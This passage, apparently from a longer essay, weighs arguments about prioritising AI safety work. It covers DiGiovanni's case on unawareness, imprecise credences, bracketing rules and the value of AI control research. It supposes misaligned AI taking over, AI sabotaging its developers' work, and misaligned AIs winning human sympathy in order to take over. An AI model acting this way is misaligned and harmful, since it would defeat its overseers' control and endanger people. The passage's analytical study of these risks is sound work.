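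If Levin's multiplier of three for the years before 2029 covers only the reduction in risk, Taylor and MacAskill's estimate of the future's value should lower it to between 2 and 2.3. Levin's advice against a two-year master's degree still holds at that level, because the degree is worth taking only if the multiplier is below 1.2 (the 18 points gained divided by the 15 missed). The multiplier could easily be that low for a student who wants to improve futures in which no takeover happens, since Taylor and MacAskill think such work has more leverage later.

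### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

These estimates all assume that work on AI safety makes the future better. In a series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who care equally about everyone, however distant in space or time, cannot justify that assumption. People have not thought of some possible outcomes and can imagine others only in outline, a problem he calls unawareness. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the example of a misaligned AI that takes over. It might fill all the space it can reach with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of that space. The value of "AI takeover" depends on how likely each version is, and DiGiovanni thinks any precise estimate of those likelihoods would be arbitrary.

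DiGiovanni therefore assigns an act a set of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. One act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every such way. This is the liberal rule for imprecise credences, applied to outcomes that people cannot fully describe.

His main example is research on AI control, which aims to let people use AI systems safely even if the systems are misaligned. He supposes that the research makes a takeover two percentage points less likely and divides those two points among three other futures. The last two columns differ only in the value of a future run by benevolent humans.

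| Future | Change in probability | Value | Effect if benevolent rule is worth 2 | Effect if it is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | −2 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans decide | +1 point | 2 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans decide | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

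The research succeeds in both columns, but in the last one it makes the future worse, because benevolent humans do less good than the AI would have. DiGiovanni thinks people cannot rule this out, since humans might, for example, reflect less than an AI before fixing their values permanently. In another of his examples, the research raises the chance of a takeover, perhaps by making AI companies complacent.

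DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The future labelled "anything else" matters as much as the others. He allows its value to be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.5, and at 1.5 even the negative total becomes positive, at +0.0013. The table shows how the sign can change if all these values are reasonable, but it doesn't establish that they are.

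DiGiovanni wants a reasonable set of probability functions to include some on which work on AI risk does net harm. William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, whose distinction between simple and complex cluelessness the argument builds on, doubt that reasonable beliefs extend that far. In a 2021 paper they wrote that no reasonable set includes a function on which the work saves only one life per $100,000. Neither side can point to a measurement, so the disagreement is about how much ignorance a reasonable set of beliefs should reflect.

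### Why the unknown effects may not cancel

Unknown effects can be ignored when they come in matched pairs, such as the hurricanes that a small movement might start or prevent. DiGiovanni's June 2026 summary of the argument quotes MacAskill saying roughly the same about the distant effects of ordinary acts, that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so only the known ones matter. DiGiovanni thinks this reasoning fails once people learn anything about the possibilities they have overlooked.

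Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then realises that the campaign could help misaligned AIs take over by winning human sympathy. DiGiovanni thinks this should change their expectations about what else they have missed. The campaign may have more hidden dangers. But people who worry about risk may notice dangers sooner than benefits, in which case the undiscovered effects may be better than the known ones. A bias towards action would instead make people notice benefits first. The campaigner therefore has reasons to adjust in both directions, which is different from having no reason to adjust.

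In *AMA*, a July 2026 question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, a reader posting on behalf of Anthropic's model Claude tested this with an urn described by the philosopher James M. Joyce. For every coin in the urn that favours its grey side, there is another that favours its black side equally. Joyce holds that a person who draws one coin should have a credence of exactly 1/2 that it will land grey, although the coin could have any bias. The reader asked why people should not treat unknown possibilities the same way. DiGiovanni replied that people can have general reasons to expect an imbalance, such as biases in what they notice, even if they cannot name one overlooked possibility.

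The reader accepted that, but asked how large an imbalance such general reasons could support. If biases in what people notice could shift the total by only a limited amount, an act with large enough known benefits would still be better on every function. DiGiovanni makes a good case that people should not assume unknown effects cancel exactly, but a weaker one that those effects are large enough to leave every choice undecided.

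### Acting on a best guess

Many critics answer that people must choose something, so they should act on their best guess. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose is no reason to think one option better. Gregory Lewis makes the stronger point that people forecast difficult geopolitical events better than chance, and so have some reason to trust similar judgements about the future. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but doubts that it applies to outcomes as unfamiliar as a civilisation spreading through space, and sees no clear way to weigh it against the biases.

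In August 2026, a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that Elliott Thornley won first prize for showing that a person with imprecise credences can still rule out some acts. Suppose a project for early AI has an expected value of 10 on one probability function and 0 on another, while a project for late AI has 0 on the first and 10 on the second. A compromise project has an expected value of 4 on both. Neither specialised project is better than the compromise on both functions, but tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5 on both, which is a reason to reject the compromise.

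This does not help anyone choose between early and late AI. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, also thinks that being the best option on some function is very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, where the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding proposed a graded comparison that divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If the range for control research runs from −0.0122 to +0.0058 and doing nothing is worth zero, the result is −0.0032/0.009, or about −0.36, a moderate preference for doing nothing. If the top of the range were 0.02 instead, the result would be about +0.24, which favors the research. Clifton objected that the edges of such ranges are too vague for the method to be much use, and this example supports him because changing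 one edge reverses the preference.

The judges reported that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. This is only modest evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and the other two had also published on cluelessness.

### Evidence from comparable past efforts

The history of similar projects might supply evidence about the direction of effects, much as capability trends do about timing. In *AMA*, a participant asked whether a good theory of past movements that tried to shape new technologies would tell people if building an AI safety movement helps. DiGiovanni thought it could in principle, but suspected that even a good theory would fall short in practice, because success over a few years may not lead to good effects in the far future.

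He also sees the record so far as discouraging, because people have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of an intervention. One of his examples is persuading people to eat less beef, which looked good for animals until advocates considered that people might eat chicken instead. Producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens than cows.

A participant named Ben doubted that such cases show unawareness. He recalled hearing about the chicken problem at one of his first effective altruism conferences and thought he had read a 2007 post about it even earlier, so anyone who overlooked it had misjudged a known risk. He also thought recent conferences mostly repeated the discussions of 2016 with more precision. DiGiovanni answered that people may have known of the risks only vaguely and given them too little weight because they couldn't see exactly how the harm would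 happen.

How far we can trust a verdict on an intervention depends on how often new considerations reverse it. Suppose each important new consideration has a 10% chance of reversing the verdict, independently of the others. After ten more, the chance that today's verdict still stands is (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 55%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 91%. Ben's impression is that new considerations have become rarer, and if he is right, that is evidence that some verdicts can be trusted. DiGiovanni could reply that nobody knows how many remain. Another participant thought that ten or twenty years was too short a record to infer much about the next thousand.

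Researchers could still do better than rely on impressions. DiGiovanni suggests comparing forecasting methods across fields where people discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods hold up best as such discoveries become more common.

### Setting aside effects that nobody can assess

Most people who cannot assess an act's distant effects ignore them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this habit into a decision rule called bracketing. Its example compares a charity that distributes malaria nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, and a wish is worth 1. The donation might also affect whether the world runs out of resources. Running out would be worth −100 to future generations, and not running out would be worth +50.

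Suppose the chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets. The expected value of the wish is then 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6, while that of the nets is between −60 and 15. With everyone included, neither donation is better. If the donor sets future generations aside because the effect on them is unclear, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

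Bracketing can set people aside in more than one way. Bottom-up bracketing excludes each person for whom it is unclear which act is better. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups for which one act is clearly better overall. The two methods can give different results, as in this example with three people and a coin of completely unknown bias.

| | Ann | Bea | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
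| Act A, heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Act A, tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Act B, heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Act B, tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Bottom-up bracketing excludes Bea and Cal because each could gain or lose from the choice, so it recommends A, which is better for Ann. But B does more good however the coin lands. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down rule, which recommends B.

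Another prize-winning essay defended bottom-up bracketing by arguing that people should act for the sake of individuals rather than a total. Aldred and Tremlett quote a reply from Andreas Mogensen, the third judge. Applied to this example, his reply is that someone could use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 from B. B is certain to be better for Twiggy, so the rule's advice depends on how people pick out individuals.

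Both rules can also rank acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. A person who kept trading up might then end with something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by extending the rule to whole sequences of choices, but they admit their version may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information when it seems worthwhile. That is a problem for someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence about AI.

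Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes, because people are usually more clueless about the distant future. This need not exclude work on AI. If an AI takeover in the next few years might kill people alive now, preventing it is a near-term benefit, and evidence for early AI makes that benefit more probable. Bracketing would let a researcher ignore whether humans or AIs would make better use of distant galaxies, but the researcher would still have to know whether the work makes a takeover less likely. DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, has since become pessimistic that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will be useful for deciding what to do.

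### Whether timing evidence still breaks the tie

Evidence about dates can often show which bet is better despite disagreement about the size of effects, because that disagreement is fairly limited. Suppose someone thinks leverage on early AI could be anywhere from two thirds to three times the leverage on late AI. The lower figure follows if the reduction in risk is equal in both cases and the future is worth 1.5 times as much if AI comes late. The higher figure is Levin's multiplier. At even odds of early and late AI, this person cannot say which bet is better, but evidence for early AI with a Bayes factor above 1.5 makes the early bet better across the whole range.

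Evidence about when AI will arrive doesn't settle whether an intervention helps or harms. Suppose control research makes a difference only if AI comes early, and its effect in that case is anywhere from −0.0122 to +0.0058. With a credence of 0.5 in early AI, its expected value is between −0.0061 and +0.0029. Raising the credence to 0.8 widens the range to between −0.0098 and +0.0046. More is now at stake, but it is no clearer whether to do the research. Dividing money between projects for early and late AI does not guarantee a good result either, since both projects might do harm.

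This is incomparability, not a return of symmetry. The reasons to expect control research to help differ from the reasons to expect it to backfire, and a slightly better forecast of dates does not settle the matter. It would if the two sides were exactly balanced. DiGiovanni's argument also does not supply a counter-wager. It gives people no more reason to do nothing, or to prepare for late AI, than to work on early AI, whereas a god who punishes mercenary believers gives them a reason not to wager.

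The problem is most serious for people who want to improve the whole future and who accept ranges as wide as DiGiovanni's. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today from a takeover can ignore whether AIs or humans would run a better civilisation in a million years. They need to know whether control methods catch an AI that tries to sabotage its developers' work, and whether companies that adopt those methods become careless about other precautions. Researchers can test the methods in experiments and compare how companies behave before and after adopting them.
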